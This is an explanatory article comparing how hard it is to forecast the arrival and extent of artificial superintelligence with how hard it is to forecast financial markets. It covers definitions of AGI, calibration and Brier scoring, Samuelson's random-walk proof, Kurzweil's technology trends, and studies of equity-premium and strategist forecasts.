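# Predicting the timing and extent of artificial superintelligence, compared with predicting financial markets

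## What is being predicted and how forecasts are scored

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters try to predict when AI will cross that threshold (its timing) and how capable it will become afterwards (its extent). Financial markets are a natural comparison because economists can test forecasts against long records of prices. There is no such record for superintelligence because nobody has built it.

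Whether superintelligence is harder to predict than financial markets depends on which forecasts are compared. Hardly anyone can reliably predict whether share prices will be higher or lower next month. It is much easier to predict that a broad share index will probably be higher in twenty years, and easier still to predict that a turbulent week will probably be followed by another. Forecasts about technology also vary in difficulty. It is fairly safe to predict that a given amount of computing will cost less in ten years, but not that machines will outperform every human scientist in a particular year. Someone could therefore reach either conclusion by comparing the hardest question about AI with the easiest one about markets, or the reverse.

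### The thresholds

Human-level AI is AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as people do, and superintelligence is well above that level. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its skill, as AI that changes economic growth or human survival at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often express this threshold as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

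Published forecasts rarely share one set of definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy institute RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual label for something near human level. Language models drafted most of the review, and staff checked it. One definition requires a system to do most economically valuable work, another to match the mental versatility of a well-educated adult, and a third to automate nearly all of AI research. The review also describes "high-level machine intelligence", a term from surveys of AI researchers, both as a machine that does most professions as well as a typical person and as one that outperforms humans at every task. Those two machines could arrive years apart, and differences in wording alone shift the survey answers by decades.

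Debate in late 2026 centers on two terms narrower than "superintelligence". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, define a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This falls slightly short of superintelligence because it need not be far better than those experts. Others use "superintelligence" more loosely. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies it even to a system that only automates AI research, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that President Trump uses it for AI in general. A predicted date for "superintelligence" therefore means little unless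 the reader knows which definition the forecaster is using.

There may also be no single threshold, because AI abilities are uneven. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. The definition still works, because "nearly all tasks" is a condition that a system either meets or fails, but it is much harder to measure how far a system is from meeting it.

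### Three dates that forecasts confuse

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one. A capability first exists when some system has it, probably inside the company that developed it. It is deployed when widely used products and workflows include it. It changes society when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

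The gaps between these dates vary widely. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although user counts are weak evidence of changes in output.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has AI models that exist before they are deployed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the research nonprofit METR found that Anthropic had finished training three new models between July and October 2026 and was using unreleased models in its own research. An outsider who used public releases to date a capability could be months late.

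Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans, and those systems will transform society very shortly after they arrive. Each claim covers both what will happen and how fast, so a reader can accept that all three developments will happen without accepting the timing.

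### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI models have quickly reached high scores on tests that researchers designed to stay hard. On MMLU, a 2020 exam covering 57 subjects, the best score rose from about 43 percent to 86 percent in three years, and leading models have since scored too close together for the exam to distinguish them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind proof-checking software certified it a day later. No human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still disagree about whether superintelligence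 is near. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, while Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes many premises of such forecasts as hotly contested.

Part of the dispute is about the work that remains. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who holds that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" and no longer intelligence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) reports that people who predict later dates point to much the same gaps, especially the slow collection of data in fields outside AI research, and expect them to hold AI back. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter, and he argues that faster progress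 in AI research is not evidence for or against it.

### Matching the targets

A fair comparison sets each kind of market forecast beside a technology forecast of the same form.

| Target | In markets | In technology and AI | Natural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's level | A share index twelve months from now | The price of a solar panel, or the best score on an AI test, twelve months from now | Error in logarithms |
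| Direction over ten years | Whether the index will stand higher | Whether the technology will be cheaper or more capable | Brier score |
| Date of a threshold | The year in which the index first reaches double today's level | The year in which AI first beats the best experts at nearly all tasks | Error in years, or Brier score on "by year X" |
| Size of a sudden break | How far prices fall in a crash | How many years of past progress a step change packs into a short time | Error in logarithms |

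To predict the timing of superintelligence is to predict the date when AI crosses a capability threshold. Its extent is how capable AI will be at some later date, which nobody can name in advance. Capability may jump suddenly, but progress can also stall, with its rate falling well below the past trend and staying there.

Superintelligence has no unit or known scale, an important difference from a share index, where "double today's level" is a definite point. Wang warned, as Common Dreams reports, of systems "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but nobody could score that forecast, because no scale exists for measuring the factor of 1,000. Most AI tests don't provide one, since their scores cannot pass 100 percent however capable the system becomes.

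### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 happen. A forecaster can meet this standard without distinguishing one case from another. Suppose share prices rise in 14 years out of 20. Anna gives a 70 percent chance of a rise every January, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast is the same every year. Ben gives a 90 percent chance in ten of the years, and prices rise in nine of them. He gives a 50 percent chance in the other ten, and prices rise in five. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are far more useful because they show which years are more likely to bring a rise.

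The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, picks up the difference. For each question, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap and average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. Anna scores 0.09 for each of the 14 rises and 0.49 for each of the six falls, for an average of 0.21. Ben averages 0.09 in his confident years and 0.25 in the others, for an overall average of 0.17. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes the probability is *q* and announces *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

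Ben's score of 0.17 is hard to judge without a naive forecast on the same questions to compare it with. Anna's constant 70 percent is a naive forecast because it just repeats the base rate, and Ben improves on it by 19 percent. The naive forecast for a price is today's price, perhaps with average past growth added, and for a technology it is a continuation of the past trend. Someone who said in 2016 that computing would be cheaper in 2026 was right but gets no credit for skill, because extending the past trend gave the same answer.

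For forecasts of levels rather than yes-or-no questions, the convenient measure of error is the logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast. If the forecast is 100 and the outcome is 200, the error is ln(200/100) = 0.69; if the outcome is 50, the error is −0.69. Subtraction would make the first error twice as large as the second, although both forecasts are off by a factor of two. Logarithms also put errors for a share index and a fast-moving technology on the same scale, which is necessary for comparing the two fields.

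Errors grow with the horizon. The simplest useful model is a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm of the series moves by a constant step μ (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation σ (the volatility), and the shocks accumulate. After *h* years the typical error is σ√*h*. With a volatility of 0.16, which is not far from that of a broad share index, this comes to 0.16 after one year, 0.32 after four and 0.48 after nine. But the forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited past. With *T* years of data the typical error becomes

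σ√(*h* + *h*²/*T*)

so that a 25-year forecast from 25 years of data has a typical error of 1.13, a factor of about three, where a known drift would have given 0.80.

Threshold dates behave differently from levels, and they can be easier to predict for a technology than for a market. In the same model, with known drift μ and volatility σ, the standard deviation of the crossing date is σ√*t*/μ, where *t* is the average time to the threshold. An index with a drift of 0.06 a year and a volatility of 0.16 takes about 11.6 years on average to double, with a standard deviation of nine years. A technology with the same volatility and a drift of 0.40 takes about 11.5 years on average to improve a hundredfold, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 years. These numbers are invented, but in general a given amount of noise shifts the date less when the trend is steeper.

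That advantage may help little in forecasting superintelligence, because the calculation assumes that the forecaster knows how far along the trend the threshold lies. If the necessary improvement could be either a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold, the expected date in the example could be 11.5 or 23 years away, a difference much larger than the 1.4 years of noise. The model also holds the drift constant, which rules out a lasting stall or a permanent acceleration in progress.

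### Why one event cannot show calibration

Calibration can only be judged over many questions. A calibrated forecaster who gives 70 percent to each of ten independent events will see five or fewer of them happen about 15 percent of the time, so a record of five out of ten is only weak evidence of poor calibration. The same hit rate over 100 such events would be strong evidence.

The arrival of superintelligence is a single event, so it would provide little evidence of who forecasts well, and no forecast of it has been scored yet. Suppose it happens by 2030, after one forecaster gave this a 90 percent chance and another gave it 30 percent. Their Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.49, and the outcome would favour the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of three to one. But events with a 30 percent chance happen three times in ten, so the second forecaster may be perfectly calibrated, and the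 first may give 90 percent to every question. Polling a thousand experts doesn't solve this problem, because the same outcome determines all their scores. Splitting the question into "by 2028", "by 2029" and so on doesn't solve it either, because one date settles the whole series.

Forecasters can build a record on smaller events along the way and hope that the skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues caution that it may not, since a person may be well calibrated on next year's test scores but badly calibrated on human-level intelligence. They add that AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, while proven forecasters have the forecasting skill but not the subject knowledge, and that no data show which group to trust more.

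Even the smaller events can be awkward forecasting targets, as a case from November 2026 shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express reports that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that AI itself had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a multiple that high was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

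If the inference is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. But events with a 4 percent chance happen one time in 25, and the outcome is itself an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, its attribution of "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration to AI was a guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The group's new forecast for top-expert-dominating AI can be scored at the end of 2027, if people can agree on whether the event happened. A forecaster at either end of its 35 to 65 percent range will then score 0.12 or 0.42, depending on the outcome.

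## Why prices and inventions might each be unpredictable in principle

Economists and philosophers have each argued that certain forecasts must fail, however skilled the forecaster. Economists argue that if traders already use everything they know, only news can move a price, and nobody knows the news in advance. Philosophers argue that anyone who could fully describe a future invention would already have invented it. Even if both arguments are correct, people may still be able to predict how much prices will move and how fast a technology will improve.

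### Samuelson's proof

The economist Paul Samuelson put the market argument in mathematical form in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. The argument is easiest to follow for a futures contract, in which two people agree today on the price of something, such as wheat, to be sold on a later date.

1. On the delivery date the contract is worth the market price of wheat that day, *X*.
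2. Before then, traders price the contract at their best estimate of *X*. Today's price is P₀ = E[*X* | today's information].
3. Tomorrow the traders will know everything they know today, plus the news. Tomorrow's price will be P₁ = E[*X* | tomorrow's information].
4. The best estimate today of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate, so E[P₁ | today's information] = P₀. Someone who expected to raise her estimate tomorrow would have a reason to raise it now.
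5. The expected change in price is therefore zero. Past price changes are part of today's information, so they don't help anyone predict the next one.

Suppose wheat will sell for $8 a bushel after a drought and $4 after good rain, and traders think the two equally likely. A futures contract for that wheat then trades at $6. Tomorrow's weather report will either raise the chance of drought to 75 percent, moving the contract price to $7, or lower it to 25 percent, moving the price to $5. The report is certain to move the price, but nobody can predict the direction. The price of wheat itself may still follow a known pattern, such as a rise between harvests, but the contract price already includes that pattern, so knowing it doesn't help predict changes in the contract price.

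Shares differ slightly because investors expect a return for waiting and bearing risk. Samuelson allowed for this by replacing the zero expected gain with a constant average percentage gain per period, the drift of a random walk.

A price is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. This is a weaker condition than a random walk because it restricts only the average of the next change. In *Samuelson Interview* (Merton, 2018), Samuelson says he had "never believed in the true random walk", in which a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac. The size of the next change in a martingale can depend on recent events, so a forecaster may know that next week will be volatile without knowing whether prices will rise or fall.

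### From the proof to real markets

Samuelson assumed in step 2 that traders price the contract at their best estimate, but he did not show that real traders do so. Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) examined this assumption as an empirical claim, the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices "fully reflect" available information. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only past prices, the semi-strong form covers all public information, and the strong form also covers private information.

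Fama recognised that nobody can test the efficient-market hypothesis by itself. To show that a price is wrong, an economist needs a model of the right price, including the return investors require for risk. If shares do unusually well after a crash, investors may have been too gloomy, or they may have demanded a high return because the danger was real.

Merton (1985), in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, describes a share price as the expected present value of the cash that shareholders will receive, based on better information than individual participants have. On this view the price is a good forecast, and its changes are hard to predict because traders have already used what they know. This hardly applies to technology, where a trend can be easy to predict even though nobody has tried to predict it well.

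*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a problem with perfect efficiency. In its model, an asset pays *u* = θ + ε. A trader can pay *c* to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay can still look at the price, which reflects the purchases of those who do. If the price revealed θ completely, any trader paying for research could do just as well by reading the price instead. But if everyone stopped paying, the price would contain no information and a single trader would gain by paying for research again, so the market would have no stable outcome.

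Random variation in the asset's supply solves the problem, because traders can no longer tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. The market then settles where paying for research and relying on the price are equally attractive. In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solved, this happens when

Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | θ) = e^(2*ac*)

where *a* measures the traders' aversion to risk. If *ac* is 0.05, people who rely on the price face a variance about 10.5 percent larger than researchers do. Cheaper research narrows the gap. More noise, surprisingly, leaves it unchanged, because it attracts just enough extra researchers to compensate. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results for one type of preference and normally distributed returns, and only conjectured that they hold more widely. Their result leaves room for skilled forecasters to beat the market before costs, but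 on average the advantage only pays for the research.

Real markets depart further from the ideal. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the 2013 economics award, which Fama shared with Lars Peter Hansen and Robert Shiller, attributes asset prices partly to changing attitudes to risk and partly to behavioural biases and market frictions. Borrowing limits, for example, can stop a well-informed investor from trading against a wrong price. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Fama, Hansen and Shiller win the Nobel?* quotes the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences as saying that nobody can predict the direction of prices over days or weeks, but that it is possible to foresee their broad course over longer periods.

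### Why trading removes patterns that engineering keeps

Suppose everyone learns that shares rise by 2 percent on the first trading day of January. Traders will buy on the last day of December to catch the rise, pushing up the December price until little of the January gain is left. The pattern disappears because people who know about it can act on it immediately and cheaply. It may survive if trading is expensive, or if the gain compensates for a risk that few people want to take.

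Suppose everyone learns that solar panels become 10 percent cheaper every year. Nobody can buy next year's panel today. Some customers may wait and some manufacturers may invest more, but the price will fall only if people build the factories and find the savings. Knowing about the trend doesn't eliminate it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil began collecting data on technology trends around 1980 to time his own products, and his planning did not weaken the trends. Kurzweil (2010) explains in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that he thought most inventions fail because they come too early or too late.

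An engineering trend can be easy to predict and still be useless to an investor. If everyone expects computing to become cheaper, the share prices of chip makers already reflect that expectation, and only a departure from the trend will move them.

### Predicting an invention

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. He reasoned that no society can predict its own future knowledge, since anything it could work out today would be today's knowledge. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, and so invents it.

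Both arguments are about the content of a discovery. Without having thought of the wheel, MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted that people would one day move heavy loads with a tenth of the effort. Fermat's last theorem, a claim about whole numbers from the 1630s, was still unproved in 1985. A mathematician could have predicted then that somebody would prove it within ten years, without knowing any of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Superintelligence is likewise defined by what a system can do, which leaves open how it works. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

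It is harder to estimate how much work a discovery still needs when its content is unknown. An engineer who has the plans for a bridge can list the steps and add up the time they need. Someone who predicts an unknown proof must rely on how often mathematicians solve similar problems, or on how quickly their tools are improving. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments therefore don't rule out predicting rates, costs and dates, but a date is much less certain if it depends on an idea that nobody has had.

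Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the outcome may be foreseeable even if the date is not. In the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they divide predictions into "easy calls and hard calls". Leo Szilard, the physicist who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions, warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of dangerous AI and conclude that governments must act before anyone knows when it will arrive. They also warn against assuming that an unknown date is a distant one. In 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop.

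An outcome can be more certain than its date, but a forecast without a date can never be proved wrong. If there is no superintelligence in 2100, someone who made such a forecast can still say that it is coming. Szilard had direct physical evidence that a chain reaction was possible, because experiments in early 1939 had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron, as a chain reaction requires. Human brains are evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence about how far a machine can exceed it. The "easy call" about superintelligence therefore needs an argument that doesn't rest on Szilard's success.

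### Kurzweil's comparison with share prices

In a 2005 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, Kurzweil compared predicting markets with predicting technology. He said it was "difficult to say" whether Google's shares would be higher or lower in three years, or which wireless standard would come next. But he said he could give a figure for the cost of computing in 2010, or of sequencing a unit of DNA in 2012, that was likely to be quite accurate. Within those three years, Google's share price rose from about $405 to above $700, then fell to about $293.

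In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) drew an analogy between progress in computing and thermodynamics. Each particle of a gas follows a random walk, yet the gas as a whole is very predictable. He argued that thousands of unpredictable projects similarly produce a smooth fall in the cost of computing, even through wars and recessions.

The comparison is uneven, because it sets one company's shares against the output of an entire industry. A single share should be compared with a single research project, and a share index with an industry's costs. An index is indeed steadier than most of the shares in it, but averaging works much less well for shares than for gas particles. If each of *n* shares has volatility *s*, and every pair has correlation ρ, their equally weighted average has a volatility of about

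*s*√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

For the particles of a gas, ρ is close to zero and *n* is enormous, so the fluctuations almost vanish. For 500 shares, each with a volatility of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.16 with the others, the volatility of the average is 0.16. Adding another 5,000 shares would barely reduce it, because almost all of the remaining volatility comes from movements the shares have in common.

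AI projects have a lot in common too. Developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, copy one another's methods and compete for the same investors. A chip shortage would slow many projects at once, and a good idea can speed them all up. The number of projects is therefore a poor guide to how smooth progress will be.

Kurzweil's second reason to expect smooth progress was that researchers come under pressure to find a new method when the old one reaches its limits. Engineers, for example, replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and then put transistors on integrated circuits. A reader commenting on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* objected that transport had decades of very fast progress followed by four decades of almost none. In 2010 Kurzweil restricted his claim to information technologies, which need very few physical resources to process or store each additional bit.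 That restriction excludes aircraft, but it doesn't show that intelligence will improve as steadily as the cost of computing has fallen.

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2013. Japan's K computer reached it in 2011 but was nowhere near human-level AI. Kurzweil had not claimed that it would be, since he expected the software to take longer. The trend in computing speed let him predict an input to AI but gave him little basis for predicting what researchers would achieve with it.

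The number of discoveries still needed strongly affects how predictable the date is. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years away on average. If it requires 100 small sequential steps whose durations are independent and exponentially distributed, the standard deviation of the arrival date is two years. With four larger steps, it is ten years. If everything depends on one discovery with a constant chance of happening at any moment, the standard deviation is 20 years, with a 5 percent chance that the discovery comes within the first year and a 5 percent chance that it takes more than 60.

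People disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Sarma and colleagues describe one group that expects more computing power, more data and incremental improvements to be enough for AGI, which would make progress resemble the hundred small steps. Others, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think today's language models lack essential abilities, including planning and an internal model of the world. If LeCun is right, the date depends on a few inventions that nobody can yet describe, and Kurzweil's analogy with a gas fits poorly.

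### Forecasts that change what they predict

Engineers, investors and governments respond to forecasts, unlike gas particles. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. Equipment makers worked towards those dates, and chip makers who expected their rivals to meet them had to keep up. Moore's law became partly a schedule, which made it easier to predict. But the schedule could not remove physical limits, and progress slowed when the next steps became too difficult and expensive.

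AI forecasts may have a similar effect through investment. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest most in AI often predict the earliest dates for AGI, so the spending and the predictions reinforce each other. Heavy spending is therefore weaker evidence for an early date than it looks. Companies may also spend because they fear that a competitor will get there first, even if they doubt that AGI is close.

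Measures of progress can also become less reliable once people treat them as targets, an effect known as Goodhart's law, which Sarma and colleagues apply to AI tests. If a developer trains models to do well on a particular test, the scores can stay on trend while the broader ability that the test was supposed to measure improves more slowly. Someone could then forecast the scores correctly and still be wrong about the ability.

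Other forecasts can prevent what they predict. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about superintelligence because they want governments to prevent it. If governments listen and stop its development, superintelligence will not arrive, but this would not show the warning was mistaken.

A public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the reaction to it, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2040 if everyone expected it in 2050, but each year earlier that people expected it would attract enough money to speed up its arrival by six months. A forecast of 2040 would then cause it to arrive in 2035, and only a forecast of 2030 would come true. If each year earlier instead led to enough restraint to delay the arrival by six months, the accurate forecast would be about 2043. The two cases differ only in how people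 react, which a trend line doesn't show.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different investment and diplomatic conditions. A forecaster might give a 60 percent chance of superintelligence by 2035 if spending keeps growing and 15 percent if governments restrict the training of large models. Judges could then score the forecast whose condition was met.

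## How well markets have been forecast

If share prices already reflect what traders know, the best forecast of next year's return should be roughly the long-run average. Economists have proposed dozens of variables that might improve on that forecast, such as dividends, interest rates and inflation. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known ones under a single set of rules.

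### Next year's return

The forecasts were of the equity premium, which is the yearly return on American shares, including dividends, minus the interest on short-term government debt. From 1872 to 2005 the premium averaged 4.85 percent with a standard deviation of 17.79 percent, so any predictable part is small compared with the random variation.

For each variable, Welch and Goyal fitted a straight line relating its value in one year to the premium in the next. Fitting the line to the whole record (an in-sample test) flatters the variable, because the line already uses the returns it is supposed to predict. They therefore also made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date that use only the data available then. To forecast 1951, for example, they fitted the line to data up to 1950. The naive forecast was the average premium up to the same date. Out-of-sample R² compares the mean squared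 errors (MSE) of the two:

R² = 1 − MSE(variable) / MSE(historical average)

A value of 5 percent means that the variable reduced the squared error by a twentieth. A negative value means that an investor would have done better to use the average. The results for five of the variables, in percent and after a small adjustment for the number of coefficients, were:

| Variable | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
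|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to share prices | 0.49 | −2.06 | −15.14 |
| Earnings relative to share prices | 1.08 | −1.78 | −5.98 |
| Companies' book value relative to market value | 3.20 | −1.72 | −29.31 |
| Business investment relative to capital | 6.63 | −1.77 | −18.02 |
| New shares as a proportion of companies' new financing | 9.15 | 2.04 | −15.33 |

In the annual data, new share issues were the only variable with statistically significant out-of-sample success, and only because of the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. Combining nearly all the variables in one regression made the forecasts worse, with an in-sample R² of 13.8 percent but an out-of-sample R² of −139 percent.

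A hindcast can also use data from after the forecast date without anyone noticing. One variable, built from consumption, wealth and income, had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8 percent when its coefficients came from the full record. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the coefficients using only the data available at each date, the R² fell to −4.3 percent.

*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from papers published since the first study. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant relation to returns even in-sample, and half of the others predicted poorly out of sample. An earlier version, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists 54 tests, of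 which 38 gave a negative out-of-sample R². The highest R², 16.7 percent, came from companies' accruals, roughly the part of their reported profits not received in cash. But among 46 variables, two or three would pass a 5 percent significance test by luck.

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, thought these tests were too harsh, because no sensible investor would have followed some of the forecasts. In the early 1930s shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but because the fitted line had the wrong slope, it predicted that they would do worse than government debt. Campbell and Thompson set a coefficient to zero whenever its sign contradicted theory, and a forecast to zero whenever it was negative. Most of the variables then beat the historical average, though only slightly. The ratio of smoothed earnings to prices, for example, had a monthly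 R² of 0.43 percent.

Even a forecast that weak can be worth money. An investor who holds more shares when the forecast return is high and fewer when it is low increases her average return above the interest rate by a proportion of about R²/*S*², where *S* is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the interest rate divided by its standard deviation. For American shares the monthly *S*² is about 1.2 percent, so an R² of 0.43 percent increases that average return by 36 percent, for example from 4 percent a year to about 5.4 percent. Part of the gain compensates her for taking more risk, and trading costs reduce it. By the same formula, a monthly R² of 10 percent would multiply that average return about ninefold, and Campbell and Thompson advise investors to distrust any forecast that looks this profitable.

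The two sides still disagree about what a poor forecasting record proves. In an earlier draft, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson showed that a variable that does predict returns is quite likely to perform badly out of sample for a long time. Welch and Goyal reply that a shortage of data would cause poor forecasts early on, when the fitted line is least reliable, but these variables did well early and failed later. Either way, the best forecasts anyone has found for next year's return are only slightly more accurate than the historical average.

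### How sure forecasters are

A forecaster who cannot predict a return can still give a realistic range for it. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) tested whether the chief financial officers of American companies could do this. In 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011, they asked for a forecast of the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. They also asked for a low figure that the return had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The return should fall between the two figures 80 percent of the time, but it did so in 36.3 percent of more than 13,300 forecasts.

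Finance chiefs' forecast ranges for one-year returns were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80 percent of one-year returns spanned 42.2 points, from a loss of 13.4 percent to a gain of 28.8 percent. A finance chief could have done much better by using that historical range. The chiefs' central forecasts had no significant relation to later returns.

The thirteen thousand forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone in the same survey was predicting the same number and the one-year periods overlap. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and still found that the result differed from 80 percent by more than five standard errors.

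Experience did little to improve the finance chiefs' ranges. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the surveys to 2017 and found that the ranges contained the outcome only 24 percent of the time after mid-2011. The average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent, so the finance chiefs were overconfident rather than too optimistic. After a miss, they widened their next range by about two points on average, when they needed more than 20, and by the ninth miss they had stopped widening it. People who forecast superintelligence get no such yearly correction, so there is little reason to expect their ranges to be better.

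### Wall Street's year-end targets

Investment banks' strategists publish targets for where the S&P 500 will end the coming year. According to a scorecard kept by the Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin and republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the average target missed by double digits for eight years in a row, then came within about three percentage points in 2025. In January 2018, the strategists expected the index to rise 8 percent that year, but it fell 6 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2018 was a year to forget for stock strategists* (2018). They had not forecast a fall for any year since the start of the century. Fortune (2024) reported that the index had passed the average year-end target for 2024 by late January.

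The good result for 2025 hides poor forecasting during the year, when strategists changed their targets to follow the index. Schwab Asset Management's *Time of the Season … For Year-End Targets* shows the median target falling from 6,570 in January to 6,001 in May, after shares had plunged, and rising to 6,538 in October, after shares had recovered.

The strategists' misses are less bad than they look, because a constant forecast would be expected to do about as well. The insurer Nationwide (2024) puts their average miss over 16 years at about 10 percent. Boutros and colleagues give a standard deviation of 17.1 percent for yearly returns in the period they studied. If returns follow a bell curve, even someone who knew the true average and forecast it every year would miss by about 14 percentage points on average.

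Strategists' targets don't include a range, and the spread between strategists is a poor substitute because they can agree closely about something none of them can predict. For the end of 2026, the targets in Bloomberg's main survey ran from 7,000 to 8,100, the narrowest gap since at least 2018. The highest was only 16 percent above the lowest, although returns in a single year vary far more than that. In April 2025, when shares were falling and American trade policy was changing daily, the gap was 57 percent, the widest for that point in the year since 2000, according to Fortune (2025).

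### Ten years ahead

Over ten years, good and bad years partly cancel out. According to figures from Ben-David and colleagues, the middle 80 percent of ten-year returns from 1950 to 2011 were between 0.1 and 12.5 percent a year, so shares made money over about nine in ten of those periods. It was easy to forecast that shares would make money but not how much, since $100 grows to $101 over ten years at the lower rate and to $325 at the higher one.

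Valuation ratios, which compare share prices with earnings or dividends, may narrow that range. When shares are expensive relative to their average earnings over the past ten years, later returns tend to be low. The relation is weak over one year but looks much stronger over ten, because the effect of valuation accumulates faster than random shocks do. If a high valuation lasts and lowers the expected return by one percentage point a year, it lowers the ten-year total by ten points, while the typical size of the combined shocks grows only with the square root of time, by a factor of about 3.2. An R² of 2 percent at one year would then become about 17 percent at ten.

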